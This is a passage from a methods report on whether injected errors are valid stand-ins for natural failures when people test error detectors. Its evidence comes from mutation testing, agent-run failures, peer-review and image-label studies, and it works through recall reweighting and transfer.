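| Same proportions | Is each kind as common in the test as in use? | Overall recall averages over the wrong mix |
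| Same difficulty | Within a kind, are injected errors as hard to detect as natural ones? | Recall on that kind is wrong |

A test set can look natural and have none of the other properties. Suppose 70% of the bedside monitor's natural failures are missed alarms on faint traces, 20% are short alarms, and 10% are alarms that start a second or two late. Testers build 100 failures by moving alarms 20 seconds past the deadline, and they hide the joins well. Nurses who hear one recording at a time can't tell that it was edited, because a monitor could easily be 20 seconds late. But the set contains only one of the three kinds of failure, and its delays are much longer than natural ones. A recall of 95% on this set would be very weak evidence of how well the detector performs on the wards.

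An injected error can also look artificial and still be a good test. For example, a click in the audio can't affect a detector that reads only a log of alarm times.

Recall in use is a weighted average over the kinds of error:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

Here *w* is the share of natural failures that belong to a kind, and *r* is the detector's recall on that kind. A test on injected errors can estimate *r* only for the kinds it includes, and only if the injected errors of that kind are as hard to detect as the natural ones. The formula does not depend on whether the injected errors look natural to people.

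### Errors that look natural

In *CORRECT*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) matched each successful run of a multi-agent system with the most similar failure in a small human-annotated set, then used GPT-5 to plan a comparable error and write it into the run. This produced more than 2,000 failures. They then asked people to tell injected errors from natural ones.

The labellers saw equal numbers of injected and natural failures without knowing which were which. They judged 47.1% of the injected failures to be natural, and 42.3% of the natural ones. They were therefore right about 48% of the time, no better than guessing. (The paper also reports that the labellers unanimously judged 52.9% of the injected failures to be natural. This can't be true if they judged only 47.1% natural overall, so its figures on agreement are unreliable.)

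This result shows that the labellers saw no obvious signs of injection, but a program might still find some. In part of *Who&When Pro*, for example, the last step containing reasoning was nearly always the faulty one. The matching process bases Yu and colleagues' injected errors on kinds that occur naturally, but their proportions depend on how many successful runs resemble each natural failure, not on how often that failure occurs.

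Kong and colleagues compared their injected failures with two collections of natural ones, MAST-Data and Who&When. (Who&When is separate from the injected set *Who&When Pro*.) They removed details such as timestamps and file paths, then converted each run into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning. The average embedding of the injected runs was 0.521 from that of one natural collection and 0.398 from that of the other. The two natural collections were 0.490 apart, so the injected runs were not unusually distant.

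Kong and colleagues also calculated a silhouette score, which measures how far two groups separate. For each run,

s = (b − a) ÷ max(a, b)

where *a* is its average distance from other runs in its own group and *b* its average distance from runs in the other group. The score averages *s* over all runs. It is close to 1 for well-separated groups and close to 0 for overlapping ones. Injected and natural runs scored 0.11.

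A detector may be able to separate the groups even when the silhouette score is low. If the embeddings varied equally in 400 independent directions and the two groups were 10 standard deviations apart in just one, a threshold in that direction would separate them almost perfectly, but *a* would be about 28.3 and *b* about 30, giving a score of only 0.06. The embedding also represents the whole run, while the error may be in one step. Embedding the clean parents would be a useful control, because if they were as close to the natural failures as the injected runs are, the comparison would mostly be measuring subject and style.

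The other three properties need separate evidence. Kong and colleagues took their 14 kinds of error from natural failures, but spread them fairly evenly to avoid favouring any one kind. Each kind accounts for 6% to 9% of the 24,843 injected errors. Each run contains 2.6 injected errors on average, which gives a detector several chances to notice a problem.

Natural and injected errors also differed in difficulty, but neither kind was consistently harder. Kong and colleagues asked eight large models to name the faulty agents and the types of error. All eight were better at naming the agents in the natural failures from Who&When, but better at naming the error types in the injected runs. OpenAI's o3, for instance, had an F1 for agents of 53% on the natural failures and 40% on the injected ones, while its F1 for error types was 15% on the natural failures and 22% on the injected ones. Some of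 the difference in error-type scores may come from the labels, because a language model had converted the Who&When annotators' notes into the 14 categories.

Natural errors also vary in difficulty. Yu and colleagues asked Qwen2.5 7B to locate faulty steps in the Who&When collection. It came within one step 8.6% of the time in the "hand-crafted" part and 42.9% in the "algorithm-generated" part. Testers therefore need to specify which natural errors they want their injected errors to match.

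### Matching errors that were harder to recognise

A much closer match comes from Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. They trained three small language models to multiply four-digit numbers step by step and to solve 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. After studying the models' mistakes, they wrote rules for injecting similar ones, such as failing to carry a digit. They then trained a second version of each model on solutions, a fifth of which contained one to four injected errors, each followed by the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step.

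To check whether injected errors matched natural ones in multiplication, the team collected 100 natural errors from the first version of each model. For each error, they applied the injection rules 10,000 times to the step where the model had gone wrong. The rules reproduced between 95% and 99% of the natural errors exactly, depending on the model. For 70% of Qwen2.5's errors, the rules produced the exact error more than 15% of the time.

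The retrained models still recognised fewer natural errors than injected ones, as these examples show.

| Model and task | Injected errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

Recognising an error did not always lead to a correction. In multiplication, Qwen2.5 corrected 99% of injected errors but only 40% of natural ones. The extra training raised accuracy by less than 5 percentage points in multiplication, and in Sudoku by about 10 points for two models and not at all for the third.

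One likely explanation is that a model makes errors at steps where it tends to judge a wrong answer correct, and it makes the same judgment when it checks. When Qwen2.5 failed to correct a natural multiplication error, it repeated the same error a quarter of the time. The injection rules chose steps at random, so they did not target the steps where the model was prone to error, but more complex ways of choosing steps did not improve the results. The team also tried having language models write the errors. In early experiments, the models often pointed out the mistakes as they made them, or made implausible ones.

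Wu and colleagues studied training, so their results don't directly measure how well injected errors work as a test. The models were trained on injected errors, and some of the gap may come from learning patterns specific to the injection rules, which is also a risk for bug detectors trained on injected bugs. The models also checked the work of near-copies of themselves, and a detector built on a different model might catch errors that they missed. Even so, the experiment shows that injected and natural errors can be of the same kind, and even match digit for digit, without being equally hard to recognise.

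### Mutants and real bugs

Software engineers have compared injected and natural errors for decades through mutation testing. A program's tests act as the detector, mutants are the injected errors, and bugs that developers later fixed are the natural ones. The method relies on the coupling hypothesis, which is that tests that catch simple faults will also catch more complex ones. If this is true, a mutant can be useful without resembling a real bug, as long as the same tests catch both.

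Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, examined 357 real bugs in five Java programs and 230,000 mutants. They started with 1,179 possible bug fixes and kept those whose bug they could reproduce and separate from unrelated changes. For each bug, they compared sets of tests with and without one test that exposed the bug. If adding that test also caught more mutants, they counted the bug as coupled to those mutants.

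By this measure, 73% of the bugs were coupled to at least one mutant. Some of the coupling reflected how much code the tests ran. Tests that ran new code caught more mutants in 94% of cases, with an average of 28 extra, compared with 59% of cases and an average of two extra for tests that ran no new code.

The other 95 bugs were not coupled to any mutant. Just and colleagues concluded that stronger versions of existing operators could represent 25 of them, such as one where a programmer searched for the first dot in a name instead of the last. New operators could represent another 7. They found no suitable operator for the remaining 63, or 18% of all the bugs.

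In this experiment, coupling means that a test which catches the real bug also catches new mutants. Testers need the reverse to hold, so that a test which catches the mutants will also catch the bug. To check this, the team automatically generated 35,141 sets of tests. Sets with a higher mutation score, the share of mutants they caught, were more likely to catch the real bug. This was still true when the team compared sets only on code that both had run.

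Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, found that much of the correlation between a test set's mutation score and its detection of real bugs came from the number of tests, because larger sets tend to catch more mutants and more real bugs. Across Java and C programs, most correlations were between 0.35 and 0.75 when the sets varied in size, and between about 0.05 and 0.20 when the sets were the same size.

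A detector that flags more records will usually catch more errors, both injected and natural. Testers can remove this effect by comparing detectors at the same false-alarm rate.

Mutation scores were still useful at the top of the range. Papadakis and colleagues compared the top-scoring 10% of test sets with all sets of the same size. For bugs where the difference was statistically significant, the top-scoring sets were on average 11 percentage points more likely to catch the bug in Java and 46 points more likely in C.

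A few mutants may account for most of this benefit. For half the bugs, Papadakis and colleagues found at least one mutant that behaved very much like the bug (a similarity of at least 0.9 out of 1), but such mutants made up less than 1% of the total. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?* (2023) compares 32,002 mutants from 31 operators with 144 real bugs. About 10% of the mutants were strongly coupled to a real bug, and 51% of the bugs had at least one strongly coupled mutant. An average over all mutants therefore mostly measures performance on errors that behave unlike the real bugs.

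Injected errors can be harder to detect than natural ones. Papadakis and colleagues cite an experiment in which bugs planted by hand were much harder to detect than real ones. Testers who try to make their errors subtle could therefore underestimate a detector's recall.

### Errors based on field data

Engineers can also derive injected errors from records of failures in use. *Generation of an Error Set that Emulates Software Faults* (Christmansson and Chillarege, 1996) starts with bugs found in one release of a large IBM operating system. Its procedure turns such bugs into a set of errors to inject, specifying the type and location of each and the condition for injecting it. The procedure injects the incorrect state that a bug would cause, so engineers don't have to wait for the bug to take effect.

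The mix of error categories in the IBM system was similar to the mix reported for a Tandem operating system. This somewhat supports borrowing the mix from a comparable system, although two operating systems are a small sample.

Some tools inject the same kinds of error that occur naturally but deliberately change how often they occur. *Maximizing Error Injection Realism for Chaos Engineering with System Calls* (Zhang, Morin and colleagues, 2020) describes Phoebe, a tool that monitors a program's requests to the operating system and records which ones fail. In tests with an email server and a file-downloading program, Phoebe observed 84 million natural failures involving 23 of the more than 300 types of request in Linux, which greatly narrowed the range of errors to inject.

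Phoebe then makes the same requests fail more often, for example by raising a failure rate of one in a million to 1%. This helps engineers find weaknesses that would otherwise take a long time to appear. But averaging a detector's recall over these injected errors would give rare failures too much weight.

Public incident reports can suggest what kinds of error to inject, but they are a poor guide to how common each kind is. In *Mutiny! How does Kubernetes fail, and what can we do about it?*, Barletta, Cinque and colleagues compared about 9,000 injections with 81 publicly reported failures of Kubernetes, which manages software running across many computers. The injections reproduced many of the real patterns of failure, though possibly from different causes. Fifteen of the real failures (19%) took down many or all of the services on a cluster, while only 3% of the injections caused a system-wide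 failure of any kind. Barletta and colleagues warn against drawing quantitative conclusions from the public reports, because companies may publish only their most serious failures and often leave out important details.

### Reweighting recall by severity

Testers who know the natural proportions of each severity level can measure recall separately at each level, then average the results, weighted by those proportions. The test set doesn't need to have the same proportions. Suppose the hospital's testers shorten alarms that should last at least 10 seconds, making 100 recordings of each length in the table.

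| Alarm length | Recall | Share of test set | Share of natural short alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 0.98 | One third | 10% |
| 7 seconds | 0.80 | One third | 20% |
| 9 seconds | 0.30 | One third | 70% |
| **Overall recall** | | **0.69** | **0.47** |

With equal weights, recall is (0.98 + 0.80 + 0.30) ÷ 3 = 0.69. With the natural mix, it is 0.10 × 0.98 + 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.47. The detector therefore misses about 53% of natural short alarms, compared with the 31% estimated using equal weights.

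Severity here should mean whatever makes an error easier or harder to detect. In Manoj and colleagues' crystal data, severity depended on the size of the error, since the checks could catch a dropped decimal point but not a 10% change. The consequences of an error may matter too. Yu and colleagues found that language models located 21% of injected errors that changed the final answer and 17–18% of those that did not.

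The most heavily weighted group has the largest effect on the uncertainty. With 100 recordings at each length, the 95% interval for the reweighted recall is about 0.40 to 0.53. If the testers instead divided the same total of 300 into groups of 10, 60 and 230, with the largest group for the 9-second alarms, the interval would narrow to about 0.42 to 0.51.

Reweighting corrects the proportions of the groups but not the difficulty within each one. The calculation assumes that an injected 9-second alarm is as hard to detect as a natural one, and Wu and colleagues' results show that this may not hold even when injected errors closely match natural ones. Testers can reduce the problem by using finer groups, such as separate groups for clear and faint traces.

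Reweighting also cannot estimate recall for kinds of error that nobody injected. If these make up a share *u* of natural errors, and recall on the rest is R, overall recall must be between (1 − u)R and (1 − u)R + u. With R = 0.47 and u = 0.20, the range is 0.38 to 0.58. If the injected and natural errors have no kinds in common, as in *DataTrace*, *u* is 1 and overall recall could be anything from 0 to 1.

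### Estimating the natural mix without labels

When no natural failures have been labelled, their mix is unknown. Reviewing a random sample of recordings gives an unbiased estimate of it, but at one failure per 1,000 recordings, the hospital would have to review about 20,000 recordings to find 20 failures.

Complaints, incident reports and repair records take less work to use, but they over-represent failures that somebody noticed. Staff will probably report a missing alarm more often than one that stopped a second early. Testers can also run the monitor on difficult traces and measure how short its alarms are when it fails. These semi-natural errors show how the monitor tends to fail, though their mix depends on which traces the testers chose.

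Another option is to use the detector's own flags and correct for the failures it misses. Suppose staff review every recording the detector flagged on the wards and confirm 98 alarms of 2 seconds, 160 of 7 seconds and 210 of 9 seconds. The 9-second alarms make up only 45% of these, but the detector is most likely to miss alarms of that length. Dividing each count by the detector's recall for that length gives estimated totals of 100, 200 and 700, so the 9-second alarms make up 70% of the estimated natural mix.

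This correction can go badly wrong if injected errors are easier to detect than natural ones. If the detector caught only 15% of natural 9-second alarms, staff would confirm 105 instead of 210. Dividing by the injected recall of 0.30 would then give a total of 350, half the true number. The testers would estimate overall recall at 0.56 when it was actually 0.36.

Testers with several plausible mixes can calculate recall for each and report the range. For example, if incident reports suggested shares of 20%, 30% and 50% for the three lengths, the recalls in the table would average 0.59 instead of 0.47.

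## Do detectors trained on injected errors find natural ones?

Developers who lack natural failures often use injected errors to train a detector as well as to test it. If the detector does worse on natural errors, those errors may be harder to detect, or training may have taught it to rely on something that only the injected errors have in common. Running an untrained detector on the same two test sets helps to separate these explanations. If only the trained detector does worse on natural errors, it has probably fitted the injected errors too closely.

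### Early results

In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2020), Kryściński, McCann and colleagues used a program to alter sentences from news articles, for example by swapping a name or adding a negation. They trained a detector, FactCC, on the results and tested it on 503 sentences from summaries written by real systems. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on true and on false sentences, was 74%. Models trained on general data about whether one sentence supports another scored about 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

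Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, found that the types of error differ greatly between summary datasets. Errors injected by simple edits did not reflect those in XSum, a dataset of one-sentence summaries that reword their articles heavily. Errors that people had marked in real summaries made better training data.

*On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (2022) reports an even wider contrast for software. Detectors trained on injected bugs could reach an accuracy of about 90% on other injected bugs, but fewer than 10% of their warnings in real code were correct. Comparing these figures exaggerates the failure to transfer, because the first is accuracy and the second is precision, which depends on how common bugs are. If one function in 100 has a bug, a detector with 90% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate would have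 a precision of only about 8%, even if the real bugs were exactly like the injected ones.

Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2023) argued that synthetic hallucinations in machine translation are fundamentally different from those that translation systems produce. According to *Fact over Fiction* (Obeysekara and Jayatilleke, 2026), Guerreiro et al. also found that the probability a system gives its own translation, a simple measure that needs no injected errors, often did as well as more complex measures.

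OpenAI had more success with code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues had contractors insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then used that code to train models that write critiques. On code with natural bugs, people preferred the models' critiques to human-written ones 63% of the time, and the models caught more bugs than paid human reviewers. The critics were therefore useful on natural bugs, but the preference rate doesn't measure their recall or how much worse they did on natural bugs than on inserted ones.

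### Four experiments with both kinds of test

Four later experiments trained a detector on injected errors and measured it on both injected and natural ones. *Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics* (Chang, Tomanek and colleagues, 2024) studied a chatbot that receives a list of arguments for and against a proposal and must present all of them and no others. The researchers injected errors by changing the list and leaving the chatbot's response as it was. If they added an argument to the list, the response omitted one, and if they removed an argument, the response contained one that was not on the list.

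The researchers edited 312 good examples to make 667 new ones, and trained a classifier on 503 examples that contained no natural errors. They also annotated 326 responses in which the chatbot had made at least one error of its own, including doubtful cases. The examples covered 72 topics, and they kept 35 of those topics for testing.

In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied false statements in peer reviews of machine-learning papers. They used a language model, Qwen3-32B, to rewrite sentences in human-written reviews so that each made a specified kind of false claim about the paper, such as a wrong citation year or a misnamed method. They trained a copy of the same model to detect these errors in altered reviews from one conference, ICLR, and tested it on altered reviews from another, NeurIPS. Their NeurIPS data covered 3,923 reviews of 1,200 papers. To collect natural errors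 for a second test, two experts checked 1,161 real NeurIPS reviews against the papers, without seeing any detector's output, and found 20 errors.

Restoration software sharpens poor brain scans, but it can add or distort anatomy. In *HalluGen*, Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues (2025) injected such errors by steering an image generator away from the correct result in chosen patches. Some patches contradicted the original poor scan. Others were consistent with it but anatomically wrong, so checking them against the poor scan alone could not reveal them. The researchers built a data set of 4,350 images to train a detector, which they tested on 702 held-out images from that set and then on 300 scans restored by other software and labelled by hand.

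*Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (Penquitt, Riedlinger and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector for mistakes in the labels of image data sets, so its natural errors come from human annotators. In Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs, annotators outline each object and give it a category. A program altered about one eligible label in five by deleting it, changing its category at random, or adding a label where there was no such object. The detector's inputs were the photograph, the labels and another model's predictions of what the labels should be. The researchers tested it on 3,106 injected errors and 459 natural ones.

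| Error to detect | Measure | Injected | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument not on the list (Chang and colleagues) | AUROC | 0.998 | 0.953 |
| Argument omitted (Chang and colleagues) | AUROC | 0.986 | 0.905 |
| False claim in a review (Lin and colleagues) | Recall | 85% | 100% |
| | False-alarm rate | about 13% | 22% |
| False structure in a scan (Kim and colleagues) | AUROC | 0.91 and 0.77 | 0.73 |
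| Wrong label on an image (Penquitt and colleagues) | Recall | 96% | 70% |
| | Precision | 40% | 7% |

Lin and colleagues do not report a false-alarm rate for the altered reviews. The 13% is calculated from their accuracy of 86% and recall of 85%, assuming half the reviews in the test were altered.

For the brain scans, how far the detector's AUROC fell from injected to natural errors depends on which injected errors are the right comparison. The AUROC was 0.91 on injected patches that contradicted the poor scan and 0.77 on patches consistent with it. It barely changed if most natural errors were consistent with the scan, but fell by about 0.11 if they were an even mix of the two kinds.

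Two things could explain a lower AUROC on natural errors. The natural errors came from restoration software, which may make different mistakes from the generator that produced the injected errors. The natural labels are also uncertain. When two experts marked errors in 50 images, their agreement was only 0.30, where 0 is chance. Random mistakes in the labels would pull a detector's AUROC towards 0.5, even if the detector recognised natural errors as well as injected ones.

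### What the untrained detectors reveal

Qwen3-32B found all 20 false reviews after training, but it could already find most of them beforehand. The table below compares the trained and untrained versions. The two false-alarm rates for injected errors are again calculated assuming an equal mix of altered and unaltered reviews.

| Qwen3-32B | Recall, injected | False alarms, injected | Recall, natural | False alarms, natural |
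|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 61% | 35% | 95% | 29.5% |
| Trained on altered reviews | 85% | 13% | 100% | 22.1% |

The untrained model found the natural errors much easier to detect than the injected ones. This may be because the experts caught the more obvious errors and missed some subtle ones, in which case they would have counted the reviews containing those subtle errors as good. The trained model detected just one more of the 20 natural errors than the untrained model did, and with so few errors its true recall could be as low as 83%.

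Training mainly reduced false alarms, from 337 reviews to 252. Recall didn't fall, so the improvement didn't come simply from a higher threshold for flagging reviews. But the false-alarm rate fell by only 7 percentage points, compared with about 22 on the injected test.

Chang and colleagues also tested a simple word-matching rule that needs no training. For arguments that were not on the list, its AUROC rose from 0.772 on injected errors to 0.840 on natural ones, while the trained classifier's fell from 0.998 to 0.953. The natural errors were no harder by this measure, so the classifier had probably learned something specific to the edited lists. For omitted arguments, the word-matching rule's AUROC also fell, from 0.890 to 0.795, so greater difficulty could explain most of the classifier's drop from 0.986 to 0.905.

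The pattern was strongest for image labels. An older method, which looks for labels that differ from another model's confident predictions, found 33% of the injected errors and 60% of the natural ones. The trained detector found 96% of the injected errors and 70% of the natural ones, so its lead shrank from 63 percentage points to 11. Part of the change comes from the choice of injected errors, because about a third were labels added where there is no object, which the older method can't detect.

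Penquitt and colleagues found 228 natural errors by checking places the older method had flagged, and another 231 by checking places their own detector had flagged. Errors that both methods missed are not in the test set, so both recalls are probably too high.

However, a simpler rule that flagged every clear disagreement between the labels and the other model's predictions also improved, from 43% to 64%. This improvement supports the idea that the natural errors were not harder in general, although the rule relies on much the same predictions as the older method. The trained detector may have learned to recognise random categories and randomly drawn outlines, which a program can easily produce but a person is unlikely to produce by mistake. Gonzalez-Jimenez and colleagues' detector of faulty sound recordings had a similar problem with randomly assigned categories, even though it had not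 been trained on injected errors.

### Why so many flags are wrong

In the natural test of peer reviews, each review counted as one item. The trained detector flagged 272 of the 1,161 reviews, including all 20 that the experts had marked as containing an error. Its precision was 20 ÷ 272, or about 7%.

The detector could still save work. Someone reading the 272 flagged reviews would find all 20 errors, while someone reading 272 reviews at random would expect to find about five. But the detector would be a poor basis for automatic accusations, because about 13 of every 14 flagged reviewers would have done nothing wrong by the experts' judgment.

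Lin and colleagues also ran a trained detector on 13,803 NeurIPS reviews and checked 200 of the flagged cases. They confirmed 11, or 5.5%, which is close to the precision in the smaller test. One reviewer wrote that a paper used the language model Phi-3, when it used Phi-2. Another said that a method minimised a quantity it was designed to maximise. The team had injected the same kinds of error, but this is weak evidence that injected errors match natural ones, because a detector trained on those kinds would be most likely to find them.

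Some false alarms occurred when reviewers accurately repeated an exaggerated claim from the paper. The detector correctly identified the claim as unsupported by the evidence but did not identify the paper as its source. Training may also have prepared the detector poorly for ordinary reviews, because the team injected errors only into reviews whose main points agreed with the conference's overall assessment of the paper. This reduced the risk of using unreliable reviews, but it probably also excluded some sound reviews that were unusual.

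A stronger model did much better without this training. Claude Opus 4.7, given only instructions, found 17 of the 20 errors and raised three false alarms, a precision of 85%. The trained Qwen model found all 20 but raised 252 false alarms. Lin and colleagues suggest using the Qwen model as a first screen, with a person or a stronger model checking what it flags. That would make most sense if the stronger model were too expensive to run on every review.

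The image-label detector's precision fell from 40% on injected errors to 7% on natural ones, mostly because natural errors were rarer. The detector raised about as many false alarms in the injected test (4,423) as in the natural one (4,568), but the injected test had 3,106 errors to find and the natural one had 459. Even if the detector had kept its 96% recall on the natural errors, it would have found about 440 of them, and its precision would have been 9%.

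Even these counts of false alarms are uncertain. Penquitt and colleagues injected errors into the same validation images that contained the natural ones, and assumed that the remaining labels were correct. Any natural error that a detector found in the injected test would therefore have counted as a false alarm, as would any error outside the 459 that it found in the natural test.

Precision also varied with the data. The team ran its detectors on 200 images from each of four other collections and checked every flag that scored above a stricter threshold. In COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, 35 of 85 flags (41%) were real label errors, compared with 21 of 377 (6%) in ADE20K, a collection of scenes with 150 categories. No one knows how many errors the detectors missed in these images, so this check can't measure recall.

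### Tests that cannot measure the gap

A study can include both injected and natural errors without measuring how well performance on one transfers to the other. *OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a group of language-model agents to check optimisation work, in which a model turns a problem such as scheduling deliveries into equations and a program that solves them. A program can produce the right answer for one set of deliveries but break a rule that matters for another, so the detector compares the problem, equations and code rather than checking only the answer.

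Li and colleagues used 484 examples that experts had confirmed as correct, 1,266 with one injected error each, and 6,292 produced by 13 language models. Experts labelled all the model-produced examples, which are by far the largest natural test set described here. The researchers compared their agents with a single model that did the whole check in one step.

| Test set | Measure | Single model | OptArgus |
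|---|---|---|---|
| 484 correct examples | Share flagged | 51.7% | 14.7% |
| 1,266 injected errors | Share with the right broad category named first | 72.3% | 76.7% |
| 6,292 natural outputs | F1 for detecting an error | 0.521 | 0.617 |

The agents did better on all three sets, but the difference between 76.7% and 0.617 does not measure a transfer gap. Every record in the injected set contains an error, and the score on that set depends on naming the right category. The natural set includes correct records, so its F1 also depends on false alarms and on how common errors are. Li and colleagues could have measured the gap by reporting recall on both sets at the same operating point. The comparison also does not test the effect of training on injected errors, since both detectors worked from instructions.

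Other studies have no labelled natural errors. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke trained a detector for faulty Sinhala-to-English translations. They corrupted the English side of correct translations by swapping names, changing numbers, replacing words with their opposites, exchanging subject and object, or having a model resample the sentence with more randomness. On a test set of 3,017 sentences, half of them corrupted, the detector had an AUROC of 0.970.

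They also checked unusually thoroughly for edit traces. When they paired each English translation with the wrong Sinhala source, the AUROC dropped to 0.54, close to chance. The detector flagged every correct translation paired with the wrong source, compared with 4.5% of those paired with the right one. It must therefore have been comparing the two languages. But a version trained on the English alone still reached an AUROC of 0.850, so the edits had left plenty of traces that a detector could use.

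The team ran the full detector on new translations of 1,485 sentences by each of eight systems, and it flagged between 51 and 433 translations per system. It flagged 51 and 70 from two versions of NLLB, a translation system for many languages. If the detector also wrongly flagged 4.5% of correct machine translations, it would raise about 67 false alarms per system. The flags for the two NLLB versions could therefore all be wrong, or they could include many real errors.

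Obeysekara and Jayatilleke state that their detector's performance on natural errors remains unverified and that their threshold flags too many real translations. They chose the threshold on a set in which half the sentences were corrupted. Their check with mismatched sources is good evidence that the detector uses the source, but testing whether it finds real systems' errors would require labelled translations from those systems.

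### Adding natural errors to the training data

Even a small collection of natural errors can help, depending on how developers use it. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* compares several ways of combining injected and real bugs. Mixing them in one training set worked poorly because the injected bugs greatly outnumbered the real ones. Training on injected bugs first and real ones afterwards worked better. The first phase provides many examples for learning the task, and the second adapts the detector to real bugs.

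The second phase also had a more realistic proportion of good code, which could have accounted for the improvement. As a control, the researchers ran another two-phase version that used injected bugs in the second phase, at the same low rate as the real ones. The version with real bugs still did better, so the improvement did not come only from matching the error rate.

Chang and colleagues had more mixed results when they added 70 examples with natural errors to their 503 training examples. The first two rows of the table cover clear errors, in which a whole argument was missing or invented. The other rows cover ambiguous ones, such as dropping half an argument, repeating one, or presenting an argument for a proposal as one against it.

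| Natural test errors | AUROC, injected training only | AUROC, 70 natural examples added |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, invented argument | 0.953 | 0.920 |
| Clear, omitted argument | 0.905 | 0.956 |
| Ambiguous, invented argument | 0.851 | 0.862 |
| Ambiguous, omitted argument | 0.756 | 0.640 |

The added examples contained only clear errors. They helped most with clear omissions, but performance on ambiguous omissions became much worse, perhaps because the classifier learned not to count an argument as omitted if half of it was present. With so few examples, some of the changes may also be due to chance. Developers who try this remedy should therefore test each kind of natural error separately, on examples not used in training.

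### Using the system's own mistakes

Developers can also train on semi-natural errors from the system that the detector will check. These should reflect the system's weaknesses better than edits do. When Chang and colleagues increased the randomness of their chatbot's output, 20% of its responses contained an error. At that rate, a developer who read 500 responses would find about 100 with errors.

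Natural errors have to be found and labelled by someone, whereas an injected error comes with a label. To check their own annotations, Chang and colleagues paid a provider $1,225 (25 hours at $49 an hour) for five judgments on each of 274 responses, or about $4.50 per response. The majority verdict agreed with the team's labels for 90% of invented arguments and 94% of omissions. Labels for long scientific papers or medical records would cost far more, because the annotators need expertise and have more to read.

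It also matters that the system makes its errors while performing its real task. Some of Obeysekara and Jayatilleke's corrupted sentences came from a translation model with increased randomness, but the model reworked the English sentence instead of translating the Sinhala. Its mistakes therefore could not come from misreading Sinhala, and they acknowledge that such errors may be under-represented. Sampling several translations of the original Sinhala would have matched natural errors more closely, but people would have had to label them.

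A system's own mistakes also remain connected to the circumstances that caused them. Wu and colleagues injected multiplication errors that lacked this connection, which may be why models trained on them still missed many natural errors.

### Matching the natural error rate

A detector trained on equal numbers of good and bad records learns to expect an error half the time. If errors are rarer in use, it will give probabilities that are too high. Developers can correct this without retraining, provided the detector's probabilities are accurate for the training mix and only the error rate has changed:

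odds in use = odds from the detector × π ÷ (1 − π)

Here, π is the prevalence in use, and the odds are the probability of an error divided by the probability of no error. Suppose a detector trained on a balanced set gives a review a 90% chance of containing an error, which is odds of 9. In Lin and colleagues' natural test, 20 of 1,161 reviews contained an error, so π is 1.7% and the corrected odds are about 0.16, a probability of 14%.

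This correction lowers every probability without changing the order of the records. It can help developers choose a sensible threshold, but it can't raise the AUROC or help the detector recognise a new kind of error. It also relies on good records looking the same in training and in use. That was not true of the clinical notes, where a threshold that suited repaired notes flagged far too many real notes.

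Training at the natural error rate is a different approach, and it can change what a detector learns. When Penquitt and colleagues raised the share of labels they altered in training from 5% to 20%, recall rose from 82% to 96%. However, they measured recall on injected errors, in a test set where they had also altered 20% of the labels. The detector could have improved because it had more errors to learn from or because its training data better matched the test set. The result can't show which rate would work best on the natural errors, which were much rarer.

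### Conditions that accompany good transfer

Transfer was best when the injected and natural errors fitted the same narrow definition. Chang and colleagues' clear errors, whether injected or natural, all had a whole argument too many or too few. Changing the list also left the chatbot's response unchanged, so the detector learned from the same kind of text it would later judge. Performance fell on the ambiguous errors, which did not fit that definition. However, fewer of these had an agreed label, so the lower scores may partly reflect disagreement about what counted as an error.

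More varied training data also seemed to help. With 70 training examples from nine topics, the AUROC for naturally occurring invented arguments was 0.789. It rose to 0.828 when the team added reworded versions of the arguments, and to 0.953 when they added examples from 28 more topics. None of these additions contained a natural error. The improvement for omissions was much smaller, from 0.880 to 0.905.

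Detectors trained on injected errors can do worse on natural ones even when the injected errors are of the same type or look realistic. Penquitt and colleagues injected missing labels and wrong categories, which are mistakes annotators also make, but recall still fell by 25 percentage points on natural errors. Kim and colleagues mixed their altered scans with ordinary restored ones, and two experts correctly told them apart only 50.5% of the time. Kim and colleagues' detector still did worse on natural errors than on either kind of injected error.

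Stable results across different injection methods are also weak evidence that a detector will find natural errors. Lin and colleagues tested their detector on reviews altered by two language models that had not produced its training data, and F1 changed by no more than 2 percentage points. This makes it unlikely that the detector relied on patterns specific to one model's output. But all the altered reviews were made with the same procedure, and the detector raised more false alarms on ordinary reviews than on the unaltered ones in the injected test.

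The ability of the underlying model may matter more than training on injected errors. Qwen3-32B could already find 19 of the 20 natural errors in peer reviews, so its final recall is weak evidence of what it learned from the altered reviews. Developers can check this by testing the same model on natural records before and after training. If they have no natural failures, they can at least compare the two false-alarm rates on natural records that people have confirmed are good.

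These conditions come from only a few experiments on very different tasks, and no experiment varied them one at a time. Studies that didn't test on natural errors, such as Obeysekara and Jayatilleke's, provide no evidence on transfer, however well their detectors perform on injected errors.

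## Do scores and rankings carry over to natural errors?

A detector whose recall falls on natural errors may still be the best one available. Testers often use injected errors to choose between detectors or to check whether a change has helped, and neither use needs the recall figure itself to be right. There are three separate claims to check:

1. The score carries over. A detector with 90% recall on injected errors has about 90% recall on natural ones.
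2. The ranking carries over. The detector that does best on injected errors also does best on natural ones.
3. An improvement carries over. A change that raises a detector's recall on injected errors also raises its recall on natural ones.

If the first claim holds for every detector and every version of each detector, the other two follow. But the second can be true even when the first is false. Suppose the hospital tests six detectors set to the same false-alarm rate and later learns their recall on natural errors in two wards.

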